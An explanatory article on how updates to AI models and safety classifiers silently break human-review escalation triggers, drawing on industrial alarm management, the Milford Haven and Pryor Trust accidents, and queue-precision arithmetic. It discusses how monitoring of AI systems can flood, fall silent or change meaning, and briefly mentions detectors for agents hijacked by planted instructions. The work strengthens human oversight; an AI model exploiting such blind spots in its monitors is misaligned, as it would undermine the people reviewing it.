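# Keeping Human Review Triggers Meaningful When the AI Model Behind Them Changes

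## How a review trigger works and how an upstream change breaks it

An escalation trigger is the rule that determines when an automated system hands a case to a person. Services that run on large AI models need triggers to select conversations for review because companies can pay people to read only a small share of them. The rule is often simple, such as sending reviewers whatever the model refuses to answer or whatever the safety software marks as dangerous. AI developers use triggers to find users who may be planning violence, and companies that build on the developers' models use them to find misuse of their own accounts.

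People write a review trigger with one model and one piece of safety software in mind, but developers replace or retune both every few months. Reviewers may then get far more work, or none at all, even though nobody has changed the trigger.

### From request to reviewer

Suppose a user asks a model to help probe a company's network for weak points. The model may refuse all or part of the request, or a safety classifier may stop the answer. A safety classifier is a separate automated system that scores requests or answers for potential harm and raises a flag when the score passes a set threshold. Anthropic added new classifiers to its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026. When one raises a flag, the system sends the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, which is called a fallback. Other products may refuse the request, or let the answer through and record the flag.

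The trigger reads some output of this process, called its signal. For developers who build on Claude, the usual signal is a field in each response that gives the reason the model stopped. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback* lists five policy areas that can accompany a refusal, and for four of them it warns that harmless or beneficial work can also set off the classifier. OpenAI's moderation models instead return a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, along with a yes-or-no flag. OpenAI's guide suggests using these to fill human-review queues.

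When the signal is a score, someone has to choose the threshold that triggers review. The monitor in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) raises an alarm the first time a safety score drops below the threshold, and the alarm can halt the answer, call in a stronger checker or bring in a person. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, uses a score that estimates the probability that the automated decision is correct, and sets the threshold by weighing the cost of an undetected error against the cost of a reviewer's time. If the probability is accurate and the reviewer always catches the error, a case is worth sending when the chance of an error times its cost exceeds the cost of a review. If an error costs fifty times as much as a review, that means sending every case that scores below 0.98. This threshold holds only for the model on which someone checked the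 scores, because a successor can be just as accurate overall and give a score of 0.98 to quite different cases.

Cases that meet the rule enter a queue for human review. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained reviewers read flagged ChatGPT activity together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They then dismiss it, find a violation that can lead to the user losing the account, or escalate it for closer investigation. In Microsoft's abuse monitoring, an AI model, rather than a person, may by default review a sample of the flagged material.

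The classifier and the review queue may belong to different organisations. Under the scheme in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic's automated monitoring flags cases and the customer's own staff review them, because banks and other regulated firms have strict rules about who may see their data. If Anthropic retunes the classifier, the customer's reviewers may not know until the cases start to look odd.

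### What reviewers find in the queue

The base rate is the share of all cases that truly need a person. Sensitivity is the share of those cases that the trigger catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it sends anyway. Reviewers see none of these directly. What they see is precision, the share of triggered cases that truly needed a person, and precision follows from the other three. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, use the standard formula. With *b* for the base rate, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false-positive rate:

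precision = (*b* × *s*) / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The top line counts the real cases that the trigger catches. The bottom line adds the harmless ones that come along with them.

A hypothetical service handles 100,000 sessions a day, of which 100 need human review. Its trigger has a sensitivity of 90%, so it catches 90 of them. It also has a false-positive rate of 5%, so it flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless sessions. Reviewers therefore receive 5,085 cases, and fewer than one in fifty needs their review. The developer then releases a new classifier that cuts false positives by 85% but also lowers sensitivity to 60%.

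| | Real cases sent | Harmless cases sent | Queue | Precision | Real cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 | 1.8% | 10 |
| False positives cut by 85% | 90 | about 749 | about 839 | 10.7% | 10 |
| Same cut, sensitivity down to 60% | 60 | about 749 | about 809 | 7.4% | 40 |

The last two rows differ by 30 people a day who needed human review and did not get it, but their queue sizes differ by less than 4%. If sessions are independent, chance alone gives a queue of this size a standard deviation of about 29 cases, so on any one day the loss would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Precision would not reveal the loss either. A manager who compares the first row with the last sees a queue that is 84% shorter and has four times the proportion of real cases, and would reasonably call the update a success. To find the missing 30, someone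 has to look at cases the trigger did not select, which is the purpose of an audit sample.

Real services have published figures of similar size. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The 85% comes from Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) and is the approximate drop in biology-related fallbacks after one retraining, on a model whose flag rate kept changing. The drop in sensitivity is an assumption made for the arithmetic; Anthropic reported that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research requests.

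False positives dominate the count when the thing sought is rare. The same problem arises at Pinterest, which measures how often its users see content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that at a base rate of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes roughly half of all detections false. Missed cases can lower the count by no more than the small number of real cases, while any of the far more numerous other cases can add a false positive.

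For the same reason, precision on a test set is a poor guide to precision in a queue. *Safety-Flag* (2026) recasts seven safety benchmarks as one balanced task of flagging or not flagging. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, the example's original trigger would have a precision of about 95%. At the 8% share of malicious queries that *PreAct-Bench* (2026) takes as realistic for language models, the same trigger's precision would be 61%, and at 0.1% it would be 1.8%. Abbasi and colleagues looked at eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked AI agents, meaning agents turned against their users by planted instructions. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied the share. When they set the attack rate at 2%, one of their own detectors produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one, even though it had a respectable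 score on the usual ranking measure.

A low false-positive rate keeps a review queue workable if the base rate is not too low. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs most of the paper's authors. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the automated verdicts and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. An AI judge had flagged eleven, including all six, so its precision was 55%. With only six cases, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%. The base rate was 1%. At 0.1%, with the same error rates, precision would be about 11%.

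### Flood, silence and a change of meaning

An upstream change is any change to the model, classifier or policy that produces the signal a trigger reads. It can break the trigger in three ways.

An upstream change can overwhelm reviewers with false positives. If the false-positive rate in the example rises from 5% to 10%, reviewers receive 10,080 cases a day instead of 5,085, and none of the roughly 5,000 extra cases are real. At two minutes a case, the work requires about 42 full-time reviewers instead of 21. A team that cannot immediately double in size will read faster or leave cases unread.

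The trigger can also stop firing, sometimes because of a change that improves the product. Anthropic lets developers switch on an automatic fallback, which sends a request the classifier declines straight to another model so that the user gets an answer. The response then records a normal ending, so a trigger that looks for the word "refusal" misses it, although the classifier fired exactly as before. The response does carry a marker where the handoff happened, but later turns in the same conversation can go directly to the fallback model and have no marker. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, therefore tell developers to check the usage record, which lists every model that worked on the request. A developer who doesn't check it can't tell whether the review queue is empty because the trigger broke or because the classifier declined nothing.

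In the third failure, cases keep arriving, perhaps in the usual number, but the signal's meaning has changed. When Bricken and colleagues wrote their guide in June 2026, a Claude refusal could be labeled with one of three policy areas. The later documentation lists five, including help with building competing AI models, which Anthropic restricts under its commercial terms. A reviewer who learned in June that a refusal pointed to hacking, biology or an attempt to extract the model's reasoning now also gets cases involving those commercial terms. Automatic fallback changes the meaning again. Once it is on, a refusal ordinarily means that every model in the chain declined, or that the fallback model was too busy to try.

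Changes in how a model responds can also break a trigger. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes safe completions, a GPT-5 training method that lets the model give a partial or high-level answer when full detail could be unsafe. Some requests that an older model would have refused presumably now get such an answer, so a trigger based on refusals misses them. Triggers based on moderation scores may instead fire more often. OpenAI warns in its moderation guide that a refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful subject, so a new model that explains its refusals at greater length could raise the number of flags even if users' behavior hasn't changed. OpenAI also says there that it plans to keep upgrading the moderation model and that rules based on its scores may need recalibration.

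### Upstream change and real change

The number of triggered cases also changes when users' behavior changes. Suppose that in the original example the number of people in need doubles, from 100 a day to 200. The queue grows by 85 cases, the same increase that would result if the false-positive rate rose from 5% to just under 5.1%. A team looking only at the daily count can't tell whether it is seeing an emergency or a tiny change in the classifier. If it mistakes a real rise for classifier noise, it may raise its threshold when more people need help, and if it mistakes noise for a real rise, it may report a wave of misuse that never occurred.

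In the audit of Ash, a change in the flagging rule accounted for most of an apparent 61% fall in conversations about suicide and self-harm. The AI judge reviewed 10,000 conversations four times each in September 2025, and another 10,000 in December. The September count was 576, which included every conversation flagged in at least one pass. The December count was 224, which included only those flagged in at least three of the four passes. Of the September conversations, 318 had only one or two flags, so 258 would have counted under the December rule. The fall from 258 to 224 is 13%, small enough to be chance.

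A real change in user behavior can occur without any change in danger. Harmless users may begin to ask for things that resemble harmful requests, for example when a biology course reaches its unit on viruses. Abbasi and colleagues measured this effect by keeping the detector and the 2% attack rate fixed and varying only the proportion of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks. Precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, so a shift in harmless traffic alone can change a review queue's precision by a factor of three.

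Upstream and real changes also tend to arrive together, since a new model attracts new users and new uses in the same week that it alters the signal. OpenAI warns that its estimates of distress among users may change materially as its definitions and measurement methods develop and as users' behaviour changes. When Pinterest sees an unusual rise, its staff rerun the labelling on the same items and send the most influential detections to specialists before they accept the rise as real. Because the items are the same, any difference between the two runs must come from the labelling.

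Chemical plants, drilling rigs and hospitals have relied on much the same arrangement for decades, so their alarms offer a useful comparison. An instrument measures a pressure, a set point turns the measurement into an alarm, and an operator with limited time has to decide whether to act. Engineers and psychologists have long studied how people respond when alarms come too often, prove false or stop coming. Research on AI oversight has only begun to study this. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), for example, adjusts how often an AI agent's guard calls on a reviewer who tires, but it simulates the reviewer's fatigue and uses AI personas in place of human judges. The comparison is imperfect in one respect, because a classifier's score has no physical unit and its developer can change what a 0.8 means with a single release. A pressure reading means the same thing after a plant is modified as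 it did before, even if the old set point no longer suits the process.

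## The Milford Haven refinery explosion and the alarm standards that followed

In 1994 an explosion at an oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people after operators had faced a barrage of alarms for five hours. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, investigated the accident and commissioned research into alarm systems elsewhere. Over the next two decades, engineers wrote the standards that most chemical plants now use to decide which alarms to have and how to maintain them.

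### The explosion

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* traces the accident to an electrical storm on the morning of Sunday 24 July. Lightning started a fire at the crude oil distillation unit, and staff shut that unit down. It supplied the Pembroke Cracking Company, where they also shut down every unit during the morning except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. About five hours later, the cracker caused the explosion.

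Pumps had been sending liquid hydrocarbons into a vessel whose outlet valve was stuck shut, although the control system showed it as open. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system, which led to a flare that burned off waste gas. A vessel called a knockout drum stood in front of the flare to catch any liquid.

The drum couldn't drain fast enough because the company had modified the plant years before the accident. *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture* (Marsh, 2020) explains that an automatic system originally pumped liquid quickly from the drum to storage tanks. The company replaced it with a slower system that recycled the liquid into the process, which wasted less hydrocarbon and cost less, but nobody assessed what else the change might do. On the day of the storm, the drum overfilled, liquid entered an outlet pipe that could not safely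 carry it, and a corroded elbow in the pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and ignited at a source 110 metres away.

The fires burned until Tuesday evening. Nobody died, which Marsh attributes to the small number of people on site on a Sunday afternoon. The refinery stayed shut for nine weeks and took another nine to return to full capacity. The loss came to $154 million.

In the last eleven minutes before the explosion, the two operators had 275 alarms to recognise, acknowledge and act on, about one every two and a half seconds, while also trying to restart a compressor. Their screens showed parts of the plant but gave no overview of the process, so they could not easily discover that the valve indicator was wrong. Marsh recommends that such screens include mass balance data, which compare what enters a vessel with what leaves it. If far more liquid is going in than coming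 out, the vessel is filling up, whatever the valve indicator shows.

HSE lists the excessive number of alarms among several failures, including poor maintenance, the unassessed modification and the attempts to keep the cracker running when staff should have shut it down. Fewer alarms might have given the operators time to work out that the valve was closed, but wouldn't have opened it. Marsh's lessons are that a plant should have no more alarms than its operator can monitor, with a documented response for each safety-critical one, and that every modification should go through a formal hazard analysis, even one made in an emergency.

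A modification like the one to the drum can also make an alarm less useful, even if nobody changes the alarm itself. Suppose liquid enters a drum at 10 tonnes an hour, pumps remove 8 tonnes an hour, and an alarm sounds when there is room for 2 more tonnes. The operator has an hour to act before the drum is full. If engineers fit smaller pumps that remove only 2 tonnes an hour, the same alarm gives the operator 15 minutes. The instrument is still accurate, but the alarm now sounds too late for any response that takes longer than that.

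### From one refinery to an industry

Bransby and Jenkinson, the consultants HSE hired to survey alarm systems in the chemical and power industries, reported significant shortcomings at a number of plants and saw value in measurable targets (*Alarm management in the chemical and power industries*, 1997). Their full report the following year found that Milford Haven's problems were widespread, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*.

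The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) describes one case from that research. At a petrochemical plant, nine alarms produced 85% of alarm activity, and one went off 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%. The number of standing alarms, which stay on because the condition behind them persists, fell from 30 to eight. But the average rate fell by only 26%, from one alarm a minute to about three every four minutes, so the operators were still very busy.

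In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) published a guide to alarm systems known as EEMUA 191. *Alarm Management By the Numbers* (VanCamp, 2016) describes the guide's performance targets for alarms as the first to circulate widely in the chemical industry. The International Society of Automation (ISA) published a standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009 and revised it in 2016. ISA credits the first edition with organising alarm management into a lifecycle. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adopted the standard as IEC 62682 in 2014, and the current edition is *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (IEC, 2022). The fourth edition of EEMUA's guide, *Alarm Systems* (2024), also includes the IEC lifecycle.

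### What counts as an alarm

Under ISA-18.2, an alarm notifies an operator of an equipment malfunction, a process deviation or an abnormal condition that requires a timely response. As exida's *Alarm Management* points out, this definition excludes messages meant for a manager or a maintenance technician, and notices that a valve has closed in normal operation. EEMUA's guide has separate categories for such messages, including alerts, events and prompts. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that each alarm should have a defined response and should sound early enough for the operator to carry it out.

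Many plants had never applied a test like this, partly because modern control systems make alarms very easy to add. Hollifield, in *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates*, says an engineer can give a single temperature sensor about a dozen types of alarm by ticking boxes. Offshore Engineer's *Cause for alarm* describes a typical offshore platform control system with more than 10,000 alarms. An AI model's refusals are just as easy to collect. Under the ISA definition, a refusal becomes an alarm only once someone has decided what a reviewer should do about it, and until then it belongs in a log.

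Rationalisation is the review that applies the test to every alarm. A team from several disciplines, advised by operators, checks each alarm against the plant's alarm philosophy, a document that sets out what qualifies as an alarm and how to assign priorities. The team then keeps, changes or deletes the alarm. For each one it keeps, it records the likely cause, the consequence of doing nothing, the corrective action, the time available, the priority and the set point, as exida explains. In one of Hollifield's examples, the alarm means a pump has stopped when it should be running, and the action is to restart it or start the spare.

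This record lets people check later whether an alarm still makes sense, which they couldn't do from the set point alone. If the entry for the drum's alarm had given the operator an hour to respond, it would have been wrong as soon as the smaller pumps went in, and anyone who checked it against the new design could have seen that.

Hollifield reports that rationalisation usually cuts the number of configured alarms by 50% to 75%. The figure comes from experience at PAS, a consultancy that carries out such projects, not from a controlled comparison. A plant can also estimate the effect before making changes. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) suggests working out how the past month's or year's alarm records would have looked under the proposed changes. A replay set, a fixed collection of labelled cases that a team runs through both an old and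 a new AI system, works in much the same way. The labels matter because an alarm log can show how many alarms a change would remove, but not whether the operator needed them.

Rationalisation is the third of ten stages in the lifecycle, after writing the philosophy and identifying possible alarms. It is followed by detailed design, implementation, operation, maintenance, and monitoring and assessment, whose results feed back into the next rationalisation. The other two stages are management of change and audit. ANSI explains that an existing plant can start by monitoring its current alarms, or by auditing its system against documented good practice, instead of starting with the philosophy.

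### The targets and the evidence for them

The first two columns of figures below follow the IChemE Safety Centre's summary of the ISA, IEC and EEMUA targets, with the daily numbers calculated from the ten-minute ones. The last column gives the range of industry averages in the Energy Institute's briefing.

| Measure, per operator | Target | Poor | Industry averages, as published in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
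| Alarms per day | about 144 | more than 288 | 900 to 2,000 |
| Average alarms per ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 | 5 to 9 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 | 180 to 350 |
| Time in alarm flood | under 1% | more than 2.5% | not given |
| Standing alarms | under 5 (ISA, IEC) or under 10 (EEMUA) | more than 20 | 35 to 100 |

The industry figures are a rough guide at best, because an average of 2,000 alarms a day is nearly 14 every ten minutes, well above the highest ten-minute average in the same briefing. They still suggest that ordinary plants were exceeding the targets by a factor of five or more, and Human Factors 101 comments that many hazardous sites would find the targets hard to meet.

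The daily target rests on the IChemE Safety Centre's assumption that an operator takes ten minutes, on average, to assess an alarm, act on it and see the process recover. A day contains 144 such periods. VanCamp, a voting member of the ISA-18.2 committee who worked for the control-system maker Emerson, writes that the published targets come largely from the practical experience of the companies on the committees and need more research into human performance to validate them. EEMUA's cautiously worded scale, as reproduced in Process Engineering's *Alarms should not undermine safety and productivity*, rates fewer than one alarm in ten minutes as "very likely acceptable" and more than ten as "very likely unacceptable". The IChemE Safety Centre tells smaller plants and other industries to calibrate the numbers to their own situation, so a team that reviews AI conversations has no reason to adopt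 144 cases a day as its limit.

The ten-minute figure is also an average over very different tasks. Hollifield, also a member of the ISA committee, compares the stopped pump with a high-level alarm on a tank that has three inlets and three outlets. The level may be high because of too much flow through one or more inlets or too little through one or more outlets, and the operator has to study the trends in all six flows to find the cause. An operator might handle several pump alarms in ten minutes but only a few tank alarms in an hour. Hollifield concludes that the acceptable rate over short periods depends on the nature of the alarms, not on the raw count.

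Averages can also hide floods. Hollifield describes a week that averaged 138 alarms a day, which meets the target. Two floods that week brought 252 alarms in 70 minutes, about a quarter of the week's total. If an operator can handle at most ten alarms in ten minutes, 182 of those probably went unanswered. VanCamp describes a plant that averaged 16.5 alarms an hour, just under the level at which its managers would have intervened. The rate was 100.7 an hour during floods and 7.9 the rest of the time. It follows that the plant was in flood about 9% of the time, against a target of under 1%.

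These problems call for better counting, but counting alarms alone cannot show whether they are the right ones. A plant could meet every target in the table by deleting alarms that its operators need. It could also meet the target for standing alarms by suppressing them, which, as VanCamp points out, leaves the underlying condition unchanged. The table has no equivalent of sensitivity or precision. The Energy Institute suggests two measures that come closer, the number of false alarms and the number of alarms that fail to sound when they should. Both require someone to establish what was happening in the plant, which takes far more work than counting entries in a log.

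The 1998 gas plant explosion at Longford, Australia, shows why a typical daily alarm count is not enough to judge safety. The explosion killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. Investigators found that the plant's operators routinely ignored alarms. The Energy Institute reports that they received 300 to 400 on a normal day, not far above the 288 that the standards treat as the most an operator can manage and well below the averages in the table. During one earlier incident, they received 8,500 in a 12-hour shift. The table's peak and flood measures would have detected a shift like that, which the normal daily figure does not reflect.

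VanCamp, Hollifield and the Energy Institute all argue that better alarm performance makes plants safer, and the accidents make that plausible. None of them compares accident rates at plants that meet the targets with rates at plants that don't.

### How alarm systems drift

The IChemE Safety Centre warns that any alarm system will deteriorate unless someone manages it. Plant upgrades and hazard reviews can each add a large number of alarms. Removing an alarm is harder than adding one, because at many existing sites nobody is sure why it was created, and an engineer who deletes it takes responsibility for whatever it might have caught. VanCamp says one common reason alarms stay on for more than a day is that they monitor conditions no longer relevant to the plant, and treats such alarms as a sign that the plant handles changes poorly.

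Alarm set points can also change after a team has carefully chosen them. Hollifield notes that changes to a control system can come from many sources. An operator may raise a set point to stop an alarm from sounding during a difficult shift and forget to restore it. The next shift then relies on an alarm that will sound late, and nothing on the screen shows that the set point has changed.

Management of change is a plant's procedure for checking the effects of a modification before making it. For an alarm, one person proposes the new setting and gives a reason, another approves it, and staff update the rationalisation record and train the operators. IEC 62682 covers which changes need this procedure, how to document them and how to remove an alarm. Since people sometimes skip the procedure, the standard also covers monitoring for altered settings and unauthorised suppression. Hollifield recommends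 software that frequently compares the live settings with the approved ones and can restore any that differ. Periodic audits are broader and include staff interviews and a plan for correcting any problems the auditors find.

Software of this kind detects when a setting has departed from the approved record, but not when the approved setting itself needs to change. After engineers fit smaller pumps to the drum, the alarm's set point still matches the record, so the software reports no error. Someone reviewing the pump change has to ask which alarms depended on the old pumps. Similarly, a check of a review trigger's settings would show no error if the developer had replaced the classifier but kept the same threshold.

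Management of change depends on someone at the plant knowing that a modification is coming. This is harder when equipment arrives from a supplier with its own controls and alarms, as a compressor often does. The 2022 edition of IEC 62682 extended its scope to these packaged systems, which are the nearest industrial equivalent to a safety classifier that a company rents from an AI developer. A plant's engineers normally know when someone replaces a compressor, but an AI developer's customers may not know about a new classifier, and so would not know to begin a review.

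## The Pryor Trust blowout: nuisance alarms, suppression and changing operating states

On 22 January 2018, gas and drilling fluid burst out of the Pryor Trust 1H-9 well in Pittsburg County, Oklahoma, and caught fire, killing five workers in the driller's cabin. The rig's alarm system had been off for almost all of the previous 14 hours. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reconstructed the events in *Gas Well Blowout and Fire at Pryor Trust Well 1H-9* (2019).

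At Milford Haven, engineers had modified the plant without a proper check, and the crew running it was flooded with alarms. The alarms at Pryor Trust stopped being useful without any modification, because their settings suited drilling and the crew had stopped drilling.

### How the gas got in

A drilling crew pumps a dense fluid called mud down the drill pipe and back up around it. The weight of the mud stops gas in the rock from entering the well. If the mud is too light, gas gets in, and someone has to notice and close the blowout preventer, a stack of sealing devices at the top of the well. The main sign is that the tanks receiving the mud fill up more than they should, because gas is pushing mud out of the well.

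On 21 January a flare was burning gas from the well, which suggested that the mud was too light. Red Mountain Operating, the company in charge of the well, nevertheless decided that the crew should pull out the drill pipe to change the bit. The crew worked for Patterson-UTI, the contractor that owned the rig. At 6:30 pm, just before they began pulling pipe, the driller turned off the entire alarm system. Someone, probably the driller on the next shift, turned it on at 6:42 the following morning and off again 20 seconds later.

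The CSB blames the blowout on the light mud and the crew's failure to detect the gas, and lists the silenced alarms among many contributing factors. Patterson said it did not agree with all of the agency's findings (Claims Journal, 2019).

### What the alarms would have told the crew

The CSB used logs from Pason, which supplied the rig's data system, to work out which alarms would have sounded if the alarm system had been on. Pason warned that it had never compiled such data before and had not validated the result.

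| Period | Operation | Sign of gas in the well | Would the alarms have pointed to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:45 to 10:30 pm | Pulling pipe from the horizontal section | Well took 20 barrels too little mud | No |
| 10:30 pm to 1:10 am | Circulating mud | 14-barrel gain | A few would, but most would not |
| 1:10 to 4:50 am | Pulling pipe from the vertical section | 23-barrel gain | No |
| 4:50 to 7:50 am | Work on the rig floor | 31-barrel gain | No |
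| 7:50 to 8:36 am | Opening the well and testing equipment | 119-barrel gain | Almost all would |

During drilling, mud returns from the well to large tanks called mud pits, so a rise in their level can mean gas has entered the well. While the crew pulled pipe, no mud from the well reached the pits. Their level changed only when someone moved mud for another reason, which would have set off the pit alarms. Another alarm was designed to sound when mud flowed out of the well with the main pumps off. That is a good warning during drilling, but during the second round of pipe-pulling a smaller set of pumps kept mud flowing, so the alarm would have sounded with or without gas.

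For more than ten of the 14 hours, then, none of the alarms would have helped, and each would have beeped continuously until its reading returned to within limits. The gas did show up in the trip tank, a smaller tank that crews use to measure mud while they pull pipe. But the trip tank had alarms only for being nearly full or nearly empty, not for an unexpected gain in volume. CSB heard that drillers in the North Sea can normally set an alarm for such a gain.

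CSB could not establish why the drillers switched the system off. One plausible reason, according to CSB, is that they found the drilling alarms irrelevant to other work. The 20 seconds in the morning fit that explanation, because needless alarms would have been sounding the whole time.

It is also unclear whether leaving the system on would have saved anyone. CSB concludes in its main analysis that the system as configured would not have alerted the driller effectively, yet its reconstruction shows that nearly every alarm in the last 46 minutes would have been a true warning. Both findings can be right if the crew would have ignored the horn in the morning after hearing it all night. That is plausible, but it can't be proved from this accident because the crew never heard the horn for more than 20 seconds.

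Patterson had no alarm philosophy and had never rationalised the rig's alarms. Its policy called for an alarm when the pits gained or lost 5 barrels, but the alarms were set for a gain of 15 or a loss of 40. Following the policy would not have solved the problem, because it gave the same figure for every operation, and CSB found that alarms at 5 barrels would have been a nuisance for much of the night. CSB also quotes a 2017 conference paper that found no drilling contractor in its study with an alarm philosophy. The paper reported between 6,000 and more than 50,000 alarms a week on modern offshore rigs.

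CSB proposes state-based alarming, in which the active alarms and their settings depend on what the equipment is doing. On this rig, that could have been as simple as turning off the pit alarms when the pits were not in use and letting the driller disable the flow alarm while the trip tank pumps ran. These changes might have persuaded the drillers to leave the system on. Detecting gas while they pulled pipe would still have required a new alarm on the trip tank, and that alarm could also have become a nuisance. During the second round of pipe-pulling, mud drained from each removed length of pipe into the trip tank, and the level went up and down so much that the driller had trouble reading it.

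### Why operators get too many alarms

*An Overview of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) identifies four main causes of alarm overload and illustrates them with a Chinese power plant that averaged 119 alarms every ten minutes.

Some alarms chatter, meaning they switch on and off rapidly because a noisy reading is close to its limit. At one power plant, an alarm sounded whenever the hottest and coolest of 54 temperature sensors differed by more than 8 degrees. It went off 105 times in an hour, never for longer than two seconds. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of 75 alarm systems in which chattering accounted for over 70% of alarms on average.

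Another cause is that engineers attach alarms to things that do not need them. The plant had separate high and low alarms on each of three sensors that measured the same steam temperature, so one problem could raise three alarms.

Pryor Trust is an example of a third cause, alarm limits that ignore related conditions. The power plant had the same problem. When operators demanded more water from a pump, the flow rose past its high limit and set off an alarm, even though they had intended the increase. When the pump later shut down, the low-flow alarm sounded.

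The last cause is a real fault that spreads through connected equipment. In January 2014 high steam pressure at the plant set off an alarm, and the operators adjusted the coal supply in the wrong direction. Within 13 minutes 80 alarms had sounded and the unit had shut itself down. AIHA (2024) reports that operators received more than 3,700 alarms in 12 hours, and as many as 281 in ten minutes, before a later fatal fire at a BP refinery. Most remedies for noise do little in such cases, because many of the alarms are correct.

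*A Survey on Alarm Management for Industrial Processes* (Zhu, Gao and Xu, 2017) lists five causes of alarm floods instead of four, and still describes floods as a common problem in most industrial systems.

### Quieting a noisy signal

A deadband stops an alarm from switching on and off around its limit by making it harder to clear than to set off. *OperAItor* (2026), which tests AI agents on a simulated chemical process, uses the standard rule, in which a high alarm with limit *L* and deadband *h* sounds when the reading reaches *L* and clears only when the reading falls below *L* − *h*. If the power plant's temperature alarm had a deadband of half a degree, it would sound at 8 and clear below 7.5. A deadband never delays the first alarm, but it can prevent a later one. If the reading dips to 7.7 and then rises dangerously, the operator gets no second alarm. If the normal reading is 7.6,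 the alarm may stay on indefinitely.

Filtering smooths the readings before they are checked against the alarm limit, for example by averaging the last ten. Suppose the temperature difference is normally 7 and the alarm sounds at 8. One stray reading of 12 raises the average to only 7.5, so no alarm sounds. But if the difference jumps to 9 and stays there, the average does not reach 8 until the fifth new reading, and the alarm sounds four readings later than it would without filtering. The operator also gets no alarm if the single reading of 12 was a real spike.

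A delay timer waits until several readings in a row exceed the limit. Its effect on false alarms can be very large. Suppose each reading from a healthy process exceeds the limit with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the alarm needs *k* such readings in a row. Let *E*(*k*) be the average number of readings before it sounds. The process first has to produce *k* − 1 in a row, which takes *E*(*k* − 1) readings on average. The next reading either completes the run, with probability *p*, or sends the count back to zero. Therefore:

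*E*(*k*) = *E*(*k* − 1) + 1 + (1 − *p*) × *E*(*k*)

This rearranges to *E*(*k*) = (*E*(*k* − 1) + 1) / *p*. Since *E*(1) is 1/*p*, working upwards gives:

*E*(*k*) = 1/*p* + 1/*p*² + … + 1/*p*ᵏ = (1 − *p*ᵏ) / ((1 − *p*) × *p*ᵏ)

The table gives the average number of readings before a false alarm. The last column drops the assumption of independence.

| Share of harmless readings over the limit | No timer | Two in a row | Three in a row | Three in a row, correlated readings |
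|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 40 | 1,640 | 65,640 | 318 |
| 5% | 20 | 420 | 8,420 | 158 |
| 10% | 10 | 110 | 1,110 | 78 |

*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) evaluates detectors that take a reading every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day. At that rate, a three-in-a-row timer with *p* at 5% gives a false alarm about once every three days. If *p* doubles to 10%, false alarms come about every nine hours, more than seven times as often. Without a timer, the same change would only double the number of false alarms. Halving *p* from 5% makes false alarms nearly eight times rarer with the timer.

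A delay timer therefore makes an alarm sound less often, but it also makes the alarm rate much more sensitive to changes in the input. The same arithmetic applies to an escalation trigger that sends a session to a reviewer after a classifier flags three messages in a row. If a new classifier flags 10% of harmless messages instead of 5%, reviewers could receive over seven times as many harmless sessions.

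This holds only if the flags are independent, and messages in one conversation tend to be about the same thing. The last column of the table assumes that a reading that follows one over the limit has a 50% chance of being over it too, with the overall share unchanged. If *r* is that chance and *a* is the chance that a normal reading is followed by one over the limit, the average number of readings until an alarm, starting from a normal reading, is (1/*a* + 1 + *r*) / *r*². At 5%, the timer gives a false alarm every 158 readings instead of every 8,420, so it loses most of its benefit. It also loses most of its sensitivity, because doubling the share of readings over the limit only roughly doubles the alarms as long as *r* stays at 50%.

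Real readings are often correlated. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) cites a year of monitoring in trauma resuscitation that produced 316,688 alarms. A two-second delay would have removed 25% of them and a five-second delay 49%. If the monitors took a reading every second and the readings were independent, a five-second delay would have removed nearly all the alarms caused by noise. Wang and colleagues note that researchers have worked out the false-alarm and missed-alarm rates of deadbands, timers and filters for independent readings, but that this is much harder under realistic conditions. Testing a proposed delay on recorded data is safer than relying on a formula that assumes independence.

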